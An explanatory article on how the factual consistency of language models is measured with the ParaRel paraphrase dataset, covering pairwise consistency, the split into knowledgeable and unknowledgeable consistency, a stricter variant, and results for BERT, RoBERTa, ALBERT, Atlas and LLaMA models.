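# Knowledgeable and unknowledgeable consistency: measuring whether a language model agrees with itself on facts it can answer correctly

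## What does it mean for a model to be consistent about a fact?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Much of that text states facts, so people also use these models to look things up. A model is consistent about a fact if it gives the same answer however someone words the question. The answer need not be correct, so a model that names the same wrong network for a television series in reply to every wording is still consistent.

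Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built a test of consistency that later researchers have reused and revised. They also split the consistency score by whether the model could produce the correct answer at all, which gives "knowledgeable" and "unknowledgeable" consistency. Both scores, like the overall one, depend on how they chose to define a fact, a rewording and an agreement.

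### Facts as blanks to fill

The test grew out of an earlier one by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, whose *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) measured how many facts a model picks up merely from training on text. They took most of their facts from databases that store each one as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For each relation in these databases, they wrote one sentence template, filled in the subject and left the object blank: "Dante was born in ___." If the model's top choice for the blank was Florence, they counted the model as knowing the fact. Such a sentence is called a cloze, and the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) credits the technique to a 1953 paper by Taylor. It suited BERT, which Google had trained to predict hidden words in sentences.

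A single template per relation is weak evidence of what a model knows. Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that another wording might work better, and they treated their scores as a lower bound. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise that bound by finding better wordings. When tested on the software library DirectX, BERT completed "DirectX is developed by ___" with Intel, but completed "DirectX is created by ___" with Microsoft, which is correct. Combining many wordings raised the smaller BERT model's accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6%.

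Jiang and colleagues saw the DirectX case as a fact that the wrong prompt had failed to bring out. It can also be read as a model contradicting itself, which is what Elazar and colleagues set out to measure.

Two different answers contradict each other only if they cannot both be true. Albania and Bulgaria are both correct answers to the question of which country borders Greece, so a model that switches between them has made no mistake. But *Homeland* first aired on only one network, Showtime, so any other answer conflicts with that one. Elazar and colleagues therefore measured consistency only on N-1 relations, in which each subject has exactly one object, though many subjects may share it. The data contain exceptions. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, found the SNES-CD listed as a product of both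 Sony and Nintendo. For relations with several correct objects, Elazar and colleagues computed the same statistic but called it determinism, since a change of answer there need not be an error.

### The ParaRel dataset

Testing for contradictions requires several phrasings of each fact. Elazar and colleagues collected 328 phrasings, which they call "patterns", for 38 relations in a dataset called ParaRel. Each relation has between 2 and 20 patterns, with an average of 8.63. Every pattern has slots for the subject [X] and the object [Y], as in "[X] originally aired on [Y]" and "[X] premiered on [Y]".

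They built the collection in four steps:

1. They began with the single template that Petroni and colleagues had written for each relation.
2. They added phrasings from the archive of Jiang and colleagues, keeping only those that were correct paraphrases.
3. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that contained both the subject and the object of a known fact, and extracted further phrasings from these by hand.
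4. They wrote more themselves.

Two more experts then went over the whole list, corrected it, and threw out whatever they could not agree on.

The filtering in the second step mattered a good deal because Jiang and colleagues had generated their archive automatically, partly by taking the words between a subject and an object in Wikipedia, and those words may not express the relation. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that, for the relation between a person and the place where they worked, the mined prompt "x was born in y" scored 40.25%, against 11.01% for the handwritten "x used to work in y". The two prompts have different meanings despite being listed under the same relation, so a model would be right to answer them differently.

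To check their paraphrases, Elazar and colleagues showed graduate students in language processing 156 pairs, each matching a new phrasing with the original template, mixed with 61 control pairs from different relations. The students agreed with the intended label on 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the controls. These figures are high, but only one student judged each pair, and the students got a second look at any pair where they had disagreed with the label. The standard was also fairly loose, because what the paper calls "quasi-paraphrases" need not be strictly logically equivalent. In a sample of 100 pairs, 41 involved swapping in a synonym ("died in" for "expired at"), 16 involved changing small function words, and 10 involved changing the tense.

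Later researchers still use templates but have language models do much of the writing. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), for instance, used ChatGPT to extend a similar dataset from three phrasings per relation to five, to get better estimates of consistency.

The facts used to fill the phrasings came from T-REx, a large set of Wikidata triples matched to Wikipedia text. Elazar and colleagues kept only facts whose object is a single item in the vocabulary of every model tested, because the blank holds only one item. This left 26,813 facts. They measured consistency on the 31 of 38 relations that allow only one correct object, and determinism on the other seven.

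Every number that follows also depends on limiting the answers a model can give. An unrestricted model may complete "originally aired on ___" with "tv", which is grammatical but doesn't name a network. So for each relation, Elazar and colleagues listed all the objects that are correct for some subject in the data, and counted the candidate the model scored highest as its answer. This makes agreement easier, sometimes much easier. For the relation that places things on continents, Hagström and colleagues list just five candidates, and a model choosing among five at random would agree with itself on a fifth of all pairs. Elazar and colleagues accepted this because their finding was that models do badly, and a model that contradicts itself when choosing from a short list would presumably do so more often when choosing from its whole vocabulary.

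### Computing the score

Suppose a relation has n phrasings. For each fact the model then gives n answers, which form n(n−1)/2 pairs: 3 pairs for three phrasings, 36 for nine, 190 for twenty. Pairwise consistency is the share of those pairs in which the two answers are identical:

pairwise consistency = (pairs with the same answer) ÷ (n(n−1)/2)

Elazar and colleagues list some answers that BERT-large, the larger of the two standard BERT models, gave to three phrasings of each fact. The last column below applies the formula to those three answers alone, but the real score uses every phrasing of the relation.

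| Subject | Correct object | Three answers | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wales (capital) | Cardiff | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | 3 of 3 |
| Yahoo! Messenger (developer) | Yahoo | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | 3 of 3 |
| Nissan Livina Geniss (maker) | Nissan | Nissan, Renault, Renault | 1 of 3 |
| Adriaan Pauw (birthplace) | Amsterdam | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg | 0 of 3 |
| iCloud (developer) | Apple | Microsoft, Google, Sony | 0 of 3 |

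The correct object plays no part in the calculation, so Wales and Yahoo! Messenger come out equal.

The score is the probability that two different phrasings of a fact, picked at random, get the same answer. It drops faster than the share of phrasings that get the most common answer. If one phrasing in ten gets a different answer from the rest, nine of the 45 pairs don't match, so consistency is 80%, not 90%. If the ten answers split evenly between two objects, only 20 pairs match, and consistency is 44%.

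Hagström and colleagues spell out how scores for single facts become one consistency score for a model. Each relation's score is the average over its facts, and the model's score is the average over relations, with every relation weighted equally. Suppose one relation has 900 facts and a consistency of 50%, and another has 100 facts and a consistency of 90%. The model's score is 70%, whereas pooling all thousand facts would give 54%. Elazar and colleagues report that the two methods gave similar results on their own data. Consistency still varied widely between relations. BERT-large averaged 61.1% with a standard deviation of 23 points, and it reached 92% on which country a city is the capital of but only 44% on who owns what.

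Accuracy is calculated in the same two rounds, but it uses only one phrasing of each fact, while consistency uses them all. Elazar and colleagues counted a fact as correct if the right object ranked first in the candidate set for the original template. BERT-large scored 48.1%. (Petroni and colleagues had reported 32.3% for the same model, but on a somewhat different set of facts and with some 21,000 words to choose from.) The Nissan in the table counts as correct because the phrasing that drew the right answer happens to be the original template, "[X] is produced by [Y]".

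### Perfectly consistent and mostly wrong

Elazar and colleagues also scored a trivial rule that ignores the subject and always gives the most common object of the relation. If most films in the data have English as their original language, the rule gives English for every film. Its answers never contradict each other, so its consistency is 100%, but its accuracy is 23.1%. BERT-large, the best of the seven models they tested, has a consistency of 61.1%.

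Even that modest accuracy comes from lopsided data. Jiang and colleagues found that French was the answer to more than half of the native-language facts. When they weighted each distinct answer equally, instead of each fact, the accuracy of the same kind of rule fell from 22.0% to 2.2%.

No one would deploy this rule, but the work of Cao and colleagues suggests that BERT partly resembles it. They built a second set of facts in which every object of a relation is equally frequent. The most common correct answer covered 22% of the facts of an average relation in the standard data, and under 2% in the new data. BERT-large's most frequent answer still covered 27% of the facts in the new data, compared with 31% in the standard data, while its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. They also hid the subject, and in more than half of the relations BERT's answers still correlated above 0.6 with those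 it gave when the subject was included. They call this "guided guessing".

Some of BERT's agreement with itself may therefore have little to do with the fact in question. If several phrasings happen to bias the model towards the same answer, it will look consistent for the same reason the trivial rule does, and if they bias it towards different answers, it will look inconsistent. Pairwise consistency does not distinguish agreement caused by these biases from agreement caused by a stable memory of the fact.

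Elazar and colleagues deliberately leave correctness out of their definition of consistency. They write that consistency "does not require the answers to be factually correct" and treat correctness as a separate objective with its own measure.

A model can contradict itself without any change in its accuracy. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, give an example with ten items. A model gets eight right in the original version and eight right in an altered version that should not change the answers, so its accuracy is 80% both times. But its two mistakes fall on different items in each version, so four of the ten answers have changed. The same thing happens with much newer models. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 paraphrases of factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. It answered 38.3% of the questions correctly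 in their original wording and 38.4% by majority vote across the wordings, yet on about 30% of the questions its answers did not all earn the same grade. The study compared only grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted), so it counted two different wrong answers as agreement, while the ParaRel rule would count them as a contradiction.

Measuring consistency separately from correctness also lets researchers test whether the two go together. If they do, consistency could be a simple way to flag likely errors even when nobody knows the right answer, because checking whether two answers match requires no answer key. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) tested how well several such signals separate right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over 16 models, agreement across paraphrases of a question scored 0.773 on short factual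 questions but only 0.547 on high-school statistics.

Researchers use "factual consistency" in different senses. Jang and colleagues use it for outputs that do not contradict the facts, and they call giving the same answer to equivalent texts "semantic consistency". Hagström and colleagues use "factual consistency" for giving the same answer to equivalent factual questions, which is what ParaRel measures.

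An overall consistency score doesn't show which facts a model is consistent about, even when accuracy is reported next to it. Suppose two models are tested on several phrasings of each of a hundred facts. The first answers every phrasing of fifty facts correctly and gives a different wrong answer to each phrasing of the other fifty. The second gets fifty facts right only in the original phrasing, with a different answer to each of the other phrasings, and repeats a single wrong answer for each of the remaining fifty. Both are 50% accurate on the original phrasings and 50% consistent, but a user who trusted consistent answers would be misled every time by the second model and never by the first. Telling the models apart requires sorting the facts by whether the model ever answers them correctly and computing consistency separately for each group.

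## How is consistency split by whether the model can answer correctly?

Sorting the facts this way distinguishes the two imaginary models. The trustworthy one is 100% consistent on the fifty facts it gets right at least once and 0% consistent on the rest, while the reverse is true of the misleading one. Elazar and colleagues split their consistency score the same way.

### Sorting the facts and scoring each group

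A fact is "known" if at least one of the tested phrasings gets the correct answer, and "unknown" if none does. Knowledgeable consistency is pairwise consistency over the known facts only, and unknowledgeable consistency is the same statistic over the unknown facts. The calculation for one relation goes as follows:

1. Give the model every phrasing of every fact, and record the candidate it scores highest each time.
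2. Compare these answers with the correct object. Mark the fact known if any of them matches, and unknown otherwise.
3. For each fact, count the pairs of phrasings that got the same answer, right or wrong.
4. Divide the matching pairs by all pairs, once for the known facts and once for the unknown ones.

The whole-model figure for each score is its average over the relations, as with overall consistency. The correct object matters only in step 2.

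Here are five invented facts with four phrasings each, which makes six pairs per fact. The letters W to Z stand for different wrong answers.

| Fact | Answers to the four phrasings | Group | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct, correct, correct, correct | known | 6 of 6 |
| B | correct, X, X, X | known | 3 of 6 |
| C | correct, correct, correct, X | known | 3 of 6 |
| D | X, X, X, X | unknown | 6 of 6 |
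| E | W, X, Y, Z | unknown | 0 of 6 |

Overall, 18 of the 30 pairs match, so consistency is 60%. For the known facts A, B and C, 12 of 18 pairs match, so knowledgeable consistency is 67%. For the unknown facts D and E, 6 of 12 pairs match, so unknowledgeable consistency is 50%.

Facts B, D and E resemble BERT-large's real answers about the Nissan, Yahoo! Messenger and iCloud. The model is mostly wrong about B and mostly right about C, but the two get the same score because agreement on a false answer counts as much as agreement on a correct one, even among known facts.

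The names of the groups overstate what the test shows, since one correct answer out of twenty may be luck. Elazar and colleagues describe the share of known facts as the degree to which models "have" the required knowledge, and the quotation marks are theirs. Hagström and colleagues add that a model may produce a fact in some settings and not in others, so success or failure does not necessarily separate the facts it contains from those it lacks.

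The share of facts that are known is the model's any-phrasing accuracy. Elazar and colleagues call it "Succ-Objs", and Faghih and colleagues report it for 13 newer models as "maximum capability". It can't be lower than accuracy on the original template alone, because that template is one of the phrasings. For BERT-large, any-phrasing accuracy is 65.7%, compared with 48.1% for the original template. Trying an extra phrasing can raise the share by moving facts from unknown to known, but can't lower it.

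### How the two scores combine

Within a relation, the two scores and the any-phrasing accuracy determine overall consistency exactly. Suppose the relation has N facts, of which K are known, and each fact has P pairs of phrasings. The known facts then have K × P pairs, and the number that match is K × P × knowledgeable consistency. Among the unknown facts, the number that match is (N − K) × P × unknowledgeable consistency. Adding these and dividing by all N × P pairs gives

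overall consistency = s × knowledgeable consistency + (1 − s) × unknowledgeable consistency

where s = K/N, the any-phrasing accuracy. In the example s is 3/5, and 0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 50% comes to 60%, as it should.

P drops out of the formula only because every fact has the same number of pairs. That holds in ParaRel, where all facts of a relation share the same phrasings. If some facts had 3 phrasings and others had 20, each fact with 3 phrasings would add 3 pairs to the pool, and each fact with 20 would add 190. Then s would have to be the known facts' share of pairs instead of their share of facts.

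Because s is a weight, a change in overall consistency can be hard to interpret. Suppose a model has an any-phrasing accuracy of 40%, a knowledgeable consistency of 70% and an unknowledgeable consistency of 40%. Its overall consistency is 52%. A newer model might have an any-phrasing accuracy of 80%, a knowledgeable consistency of 65% and an unknowledgeable consistency of 35%. Its overall consistency is 59%, so it looks more consistent even though both components are lower.

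The component scores have the opposite problem, since they can change even when the same pairs of answers match as before. Suppose the model now gets one phrasing of fact E right and gives three different wrong answers to the others. E still has no matching pairs, so overall consistency stays at 60%. But E now counts as a known fact, so knowledgeable consistency falls from 67% to 50%, with 12 of 24 pairs matching. Unknowledgeable consistency rises from 50% to 100%, because D is the only unknown fact left. With hundreds of facts per relation, a single fact matters far less, but the same thing happens whenever one model knows many more facts than another. Each model's scores then cover a different set of facts, and part of any difference between the models' scores comes from how the facts were sorted into known and unknown.

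### The 2021 results

Elazar and colleagues computed the split for three versions of BERT and two sizes each of RoBERTa and ALBERT, which are later models built on BERT's design. All seven date from 2018 and 2019, so the results don't describe current models. The results are percentages averaged over relations, and the figure after each ± is the standard deviation across relations.

| Model | Any-phrasing accuracy | Knowledgeable consistency | Unknowledgeable consistency | Overall consistency |
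|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 63.0 ± 19.9 | 63.8 ± 24.5 | 46.5 ± 21.7 | 58.5 ± 24.2 |
| BERT-large | 65.7 ± 22.1 | 65.2 ± 23.8 | 48.1 ± 20.2 | 61.1 ± 23.0 |
| BERT-large, whole-word masking | 64.9 ± 20.3 | 65.3 ± 25.1 | 49.5 ± 20.1 | 60.9 ± 24.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 56.2 ± 22.7 | 56.3 ± 19.0 | 43.9 ± 15.8 | 52.1 ± 17.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 60.1 ± 22.3 | 60.5 ± 21.1 | 46.8 ± 18.0 | 56.3 ± 20.4 |
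| ALBERT-base | 45.8 ± 23.7 | 56.3 ± 22.0 | 41.4 ± 17.3 | 49.8 ± 20.1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 58.8 ± 23.8 | 57.5 ± 23.8 | 40.5 ± 16.4 | 52.1 ± 22.4 |

Knowledgeable consistency ranges from 56.3% to 65.3%, and unknowledgeable consistency from 40.5% to 49.5%. Every model is more consistent on known facts, by 12 to 17 percentage points. Even so, the models give different answers to two phrasings of a known fact at least a third of the time.

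The split also reveals differences between models with the same overall consistency. RoBERTa-base and ALBERT-xxlarge both score 52.1% overall, but ALBERT-xxlarge is slightly more consistent on its known facts and 3.4 points less consistent on its unknown ones. A trivial rule that always gives the most common object scores 100% on both halves, and only its low any-phrasing accuracy shows that it is a poor model.

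The averages in the table do not exactly satisfy the formula above. For BERT-large, the formula gives 0.657 × 65.2% + 0.343 × 48.1%, or 59.3%, but the reported overall consistency is 61.1%. This difference can arise without a mistake in either figure. The formula holds within each relation, but the table averages each quantity over relations, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

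Two invented relations show how the difference arises:

| | Any-phrasing accuracy | Knowledgeable | Unknowledgeable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation 1 | 90% | 80% | 40% | 76% |
| Relation 2 | 30% | 50% | 40% | 43% |
| Average | 60% | 65% | 40% | 59.5% |

Putting the three averages on the left into the formula gives 55% instead of 59.5%. The result is lower because the relation with more known facts also has the wider gap between its two scores, and averaging each column separately loses that connection. If every relation had the same gap, the formula would give the exact overall average.

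All seven models in the 2021 table have a shortfall of this kind, between 1.1 and 1.8 points. This suggests that known facts had the largest advantage in consistency in the relations where the models knew most. The shortfall could also arise if the columns average over slightly different relations, since a relation with no unknown facts has no value for unknowledgeable consistency.

The standard deviations are often larger than the gap between the two scores, but they measure how much relations differ from each other, not how uncertain the average is. If the 31 relations were a random sample, a standard deviation of 24 points would give the average a standard error of about 4 points, well below BERT-large's gap of 17. Because the relations vary so much, the average is a poor guide to any particular one, and the table doesn't show whether the gap closes or reverses in some of them. The results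 from the seven models are also not independent confirmations, because the models are closely related and were evaluated on the same test.

### The same split on later models

In 2023, Hagström and colleagues repeated the calculation on their cleaned version of ParaRel, which has 30 relations and no duplicated subjects within a relation. BERT-large scored almost the same as before, with 64% for known facts and 47% for unknown ones. The gap was wider for a much bigger model, Meta's largest LLaMA (65 billion parameters), which scored 73% and 50%. LLaMA answered 75% of the original templates correctly, so at least three quarters of its facts were known. Its overall consistency of 71% therefore mostly reflects known facts, and its unknowledgeable consistency was measured on at most a quarter of the data.

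Atlas retrieves 20 passages from Wikipedia before it answers. Its smaller version scored 75% on known facts and 59% on unknown ones, compared with 65% and 51% without the passages. A fact can count as known for Atlas because the answer was in a passage it had just retrieved, so the label doesn't necessarily mean that the model stored the fact in training.

More recently, Bajpai, Goyal and colleagues (2024) used the same terms with a different rule in *Temporally Consistent Factuality Probing for Large Language Models*. They tested models on sentences about order in time, such as "Linkin Park released Hybrid Theory just before ___", where the answer is the album Meteora. With two worked examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had the highest knowledgeable consistency of the LLaMA models, 43.29%. The study reports a 10-point difference between knowledgeable and unknowledgeable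 consistency.

These figures are not comparable with the ParaRel figures, because Bajpai and colleagues define the two groups by phrasing rather than by fact. A phrasing belongs to the known group if it produced a correct answer at least once, for any item. This condition was much easier to meet in their test, where 35.04% of phrasings produced a correct answer at least once but only 16.18% of objects were predicted correctly at least once. The split would be useless on ParaRel, because every phrasing produced a correct answer at least once with each of the seven models, which would leave the unknown group empty.

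### Why are known facts more consistent?

Elazar and colleagues conclude that a model is more consistent on facts that can be extracted from it. They also infer that a large part of the data is missing from the models, since even BERT-large failed on more than a third of the facts under every phrasing. On this account, a model can retrieve a stored fact under many phrasings but has to guess when the fact isn't stored, and its guesses change with the phrasing.

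The gap fits this account, and the sorting rule would not produce it by itself, even though the same answers are used both to sort the facts and to score them. For a model that only guesses, the rule has the opposite effect, because four different guesses are more likely to include the correct answer than one guess repeated four times. If a model picks at random from five candidates for each of four phrasings, about 59% of facts will count as known, and its knowledgeable consistency will be 17%, compared with an unknowledgeable consistency of 25%. The real models show the opposite pattern, so something other than random guessing must make their answers to known facts agree.

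The 2021 paper also found a strong correlation between accuracy and consistency in every model, with coefficients from 0.67 for RoBERTa-base to 0.82 for BERT-large, presumably calculated across relations. This is weaker evidence than the gap between known and unknown facts, because guessing alone could produce a correlation across relations. Relations differ in how many candidate answers they have, and a shorter list makes a random guess more likely both to be right and to match another guess. Both chances are 20% with five continents and 1% with a hundred cities. The gap between known and unknown facts is less affected by this because each relation normally contributes to both averages.

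Differences between facts in the same relation can still affect the gap between the two scores. Some facts are easy to answer for reasons that have little to do with memory, and the same reasons make the answers agree. The Nokia N9 is made by Nokia, and a model can get this right under almost any phrasing by copying a word from the question. Hagström and colleagues looked at nine relations where such overlap is common. BERT-large's consistency was 81% when the subject's name resembled the answer and 55% when it didn't. For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the figures were 86% and 76%. Copying puts such facts among the known ones and raises the consistency score for that group, even if the model has stored nothing about the product. Measuring how much of the gap comes from copying would require recomputing both scores without these facts.

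The cue can be subtler than a shared word. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with Sweden because it has learned where she was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. To collect clear cases of the second kind, they filled ParaRel phrasings with invented names. They kept an answer if it was among the model's top three for at least five phrasings and they could trace it to a single bias, such as the form of the name. This standard of agreement is looser than ParaRel's, which compares only the top answers. They found examples covering 2,062 invented facts for Llama 2 13B, which gave stable answers across phrasings even though it cannot have memorised anything about people who do not exist.

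With a real person, the same habit will often give the right country under every phrasing. That fact then counts as known and perfectly consistent, just as if the model had memorised it. So the correlation does not distinguish recall from the use of a reliable cue, and both may contribute to the gap.

Accuracy and consistency do not always rise together. Elazar and colleagues also tested versions of RoBERTa trained on different amounts of text. The one trained on a million words or word fragments was 11.2% accurate and 37.1% consistent, while one trained on 100 million was 22.1% accurate but only 31.5% consistent. The first was also a much smaller network, so the amount of text may not be the cause of these differences.

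## Why can knowledgeable consistency overstate truthfulness?

In the example from Elazar and colleagues, BERT-large answered Nissan once and Renault twice when asked who makes the Nissan Livina Geniss. Because one answer is correct, the fact counts as known, but the only two answers that match are both Renault. The model's knowledgeable consistency on this fact therefore comes entirely from repeating a mistake.

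Hagström and colleagues object in an appendix that the score also counts false matches, so it can mislead anyone who wants to know how closely a model keeps to the true answer. They propose a stricter score that counts a pair only if the two answers agree and are both correct. They call it "K-know Cons", though "strict knowledgeable consistency" is easier to follow. The Nissan example scores 1 out of 3 on the original measure and 0 out of 3 on the strict one.

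### The two formulas

Take a known fact with n phrasings. Let c be the number of phrasings that get the correct answer, and let m_w be the number that get a particular wrong answer w. A group of k identical answers contains k(k−1)/2 pairs, which is written C(k,2). For this one fact,

knowledgeable consistency = [C(c,2) + Σ_w C(m_w,2)] ÷ C(n,2)

strict knowledgeable consistency = C(c,2) ÷ C(n,2)

The sum in the first formula runs over the model's wrong answers and counts the pairs that give the same one. The strict score omits this sum. For the Nissan, n is 3, c is 1 and m_Renault is 2, so the correct answers contribute no pairs and the wrong ones contribute one.

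The known facts from the earlier five-fact example, with four phrasings each, come out as follows:

| Fact | Answers | Knowledgeable | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct, correct, correct, correct | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| B | correct, X, X, X | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C | correct, correct, correct, X | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| All three | | 12 of 18 (67%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |

Facts B and C tie on the original measure, but the strict score separates them. Of the 18 matching pairs across all five facts, nine share a true answer, three share a false answer about a known fact (all from B), and six share a false answer about an unknown fact (all from D).

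With more phrasings, the original measure can rank a fact the model mostly gets wrong above one it mostly gets right. Suppose each fact has eight phrasings, which make 28 pairs. If one phrasing gets the correct answer and the other seven share a single error, 21 pairs match and the fact scores 75%. If six phrasings get the correct answer and the other two get different wrong ones, only 15 pairs match and the fact scores 54%. The strict scores for these two facts are 0% and 54%.

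The two measures differ most in the first of these patterns, where one phrasing is right and all the others share an error. The difference is then (n−2)/n, where n is the number of phrasings. With two phrasings the difference is zero, because at least one answer to a known fact is correct and the other can match it only by also being correct. The difference can reach 33 percentage points with three phrasings and 90 with twenty. ParaRel has between 2 and 20 phrasings per relation, so false agreement can widen the difference much more for some relations than for others.

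Adding phrasings can therefore make the problem worse. If a model repeats one wrong answer under all nine phrasings of a fact, the fact counts as unknown and is left out of knowledgeable consistency. If a tenth phrasing then happens to draw the correct answer, the fact becomes known, and 36 of its 45 pairs of phrasings match, all on the same wrong answer. Its score of 80% is well above BERT-large's average for known facts, so the fact raises the average even though the model gets it wrong under nine of the ten phrasings.

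### What the strict score measures

The strict formula depends only on the number of correct answers, c, and the number of phrasings, n. Two models with the same number of correct answers on a fact therefore get the same strict score, even if one always makes the same mistake and the other makes a new one each time. The strict score is the chance that the model answers both of two randomly picked phrasings correctly. With one phrasing, the chance is c/n, the ordinary accuracy over phrasings. With all n, it is all-phrasing accuracy. The strict score lies between these two and is arguably closer in kind to an accuracy score than to a consistency score.

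The strict score also falls faster than accuracy does. A fact with six correct answers out of eight has an accuracy of 75% but a strict score of 54%, and with four correct out of eight the strict score is 21%. BERT-large has an average strict score of 57%. If its correct answers were spread evenly over the known facts, it would have to be right about three quarters of the time to get that score. Its accuracy on known facts would be 57% only if it got every phrasing right for some facts and almost none right for the rest.

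The original measure is still the right one for comparing known facts with unknown ones, as Elazar and colleagues did. The strict score doesn't work for that comparison because the model never answers unknown facts correctly, so they always score zero. Hagström and colleagues' objection applies when someone takes high knowledgeable consistency to mean that the model reliably answers correctly.

### How large is the overstatement?

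Hagström and colleagues report both scores for ten models or settings on their cleaned version of ParaRel. Atlas was built from T5-base, and the "no passages" row is Atlas answering without its retrieved text. The scores are percentages averaged over 30 relations, and the number after each ± is the standard deviation over relations. The last column is the difference between the two averages.

| Model | Knowledgeable | Strict | Gap |
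|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 63 ± 25 | 56 ± 29 | 7 |
| BERT-large | 64 ± 24 | 57 ± 28 | 7 |
| T5-base | 64 ± 23 | 56 ± 26 | 8 |
| Atlas-base, no passages | 65 ± 24 | 57 ± 28 | 8 |
| Atlas-base | 75 ± 15 | 71 ± 17 | 4 |
| Atlas-large | 78 ± 14 | 74 ± 15 | 4 |
| LLaMA 7B | 69 ± 18 | 63 ± 22 | 6 |
| LLaMA 13B | 71 ± 17 | 65 ± 20 | 6 |
| LLaMA 33B | 72 ± 17 | 67 ± 19 | 5 |
| LLaMA 65B | 73 ± 16 | 69 ± 18 | 4 |

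The gap is between 4 and 8 points. For BERT-large, roughly one in nine of the matching pairs on known facts agrees on a wrong answer (7 points out of 64), compared with about one in eighteen for LLaMA 65B. So the extreme cases above are possible but can't be typical, because most matching pairs on known facts agree on the correct answer.

The choice of measure also has little effect on how the models rank. A few pairs of models tie on one measure but not the other, but switching from the original score to the strict one never reverses the order of two models. Hagström and colleagues report similar trends on the two measures.

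The gap narrows from 6 points in LLaMA 7B to 4 in LLaMA 65B, partly because the larger model makes fewer mistakes on known facts, so fewer pairs can agree on a wrong answer. In LLaMA 7B, 37% of the pairs on known facts contain at least one wrong answer, compared with 31% in LLaMA 65B. If wrong answers matched at the same rate in both models, that difference alone would narrow the gap from 6 points to 5. The remaining point could easily be due to rounding, because the published scores have only two digits. Access to the passages narrows the gap more for Atlas-base, from 8 points to 4, though the set of known facts differs somewhat between the two settings.

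*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a related pattern for overall consistency. Among smaller models, accuracy was negatively correlated with the share of questions answered consistently across paraphrases (−0.51). Among larger models, the correlation was strongly positive (0.79). These figures cover all questions, known and unknown, but they also suggest that consistency is least reliable as a sign of truth in weak models.

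The gap is small compared with the standard deviations, so the choice of relation affects the score far more than the choice between the two measures. The original score is never lower than the strict one, because every pair that counts towards the strict score also counts towards the original.

The averages don't show which relations have the most false agreement. In every row of the table, the strict scores vary more across relations than the original scores do. Subtracting the same number of points from every relation would leave the spread unchanged, so some relations must lose more than others. An average loss of 7 points could mean that six relations lose 35 points each and the other 24 lose none, and the published figures don't show how uneven the real losses are. Anyone who relies on a model for one kind of fact, such as who makes a product, would need both the original and strict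 scores for that relation.

The strict column also shows that the 2021 finding that models are more consistent on known facts holds even when repeated mistakes on those facts are excluded. For BERT-large, correct matches alone make up 57% of the pairs on known facts, while matches of any kind make up 47% of the pairs on unknown ones. The figure for known facts is also higher in the other nine rows.

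### Which pairs go in the denominator?

Hagström and colleagues define the strict score in a single sentence, as "the pairwise consistency of prompts, where both prompts agree and are both correct". That settles which pairs to count but not what to divide them by. The formula above assumes that the denominator is every pair for every known fact, as in the original measure. The nine true matches in the five-fact example give quite different scores under other choices:

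| Denominator | Strict score |
|---|---|
| All pairs for known facts | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| All pairs for all facts | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Matching pairs for known facts | 9 of 12 (75%) |

The published results help to choose between them. If BERT-large's 57% were a share of all pairs for all facts, its overall consistency of 60% would leave only 3% of pairs for agreement on wrong answers. But matching pairs from unknown facts alone make up about 16% of all pairs, since unknown facts were about a third of the data in 2021 and 47% of their pairs match. Averaging over relations makes this estimate inexact, but not by enough to explain the difference.

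The third option is harder to rule out from averages alone. But if the strict score were a share of matching pairs, it could be higher than knowledgeable consistency. A model that often contradicted itself but never repeated a mistake would score 100%. In the published table, the strict score is lower in all ten rows, and never by more than 8 points. Dividing by all pairs for known facts guarantees that it can't be higher. That the score is calculated this way is still an assumption, but it is the most natural reading of a measure that the paper presents as an extension of knowledgeable consistency.

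The choice of denominator affects comparisons between studies. With all facts in the denominator, BERT-large's strict score would drop from 57% to roughly 40%, even though its answers stayed the same. *UniArk* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses this wider denominator. For each fact, known or not, it divides the number of pairs that agree on the correct answer by the total number of pairs. It reports results for BERT-large after adapter-tuning, which trains small extra layers for each relation and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. On ParaRel, 65.2% of this model's pairs matched, and 45.8% matched on the correct answer. The remaining 19.4 points, about 30% of all its agreement, were agreement on a wrong answer. For RoBERTa-large, the two scores were 60.4% and 37.3%, so 38% of its agreement was on a wrong answer.

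These shares are about three times as large as the one in nine for BERT-large's known facts. Yang and colleagues tuned their models, tested 25 relations instead of 30, and let the models give answers such as "It" that are on no candidate list. But the main reason for the gap is probably that their figures include unknown facts, where every match is on a wrong answer. For untuned BERT-large, the same rough calculation as before suggests that about 5% of all pairs agree on a wrong answer to a known fact, and about 16% agree on a wrong answer to an unknown one. Most of the model's repeated mistakes therefore concern unknown facts, which knowledgeable consistency already leaves out, and the strict score corrects only for the smaller share that concerns known facts.

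### When the "wrong" answer is true

The strict score depends much more on the answer key than the original score does, because it uses the key to judge every pair, not just to sort the facts. A true answer that differs from the listed one counts as an error each time it appears.

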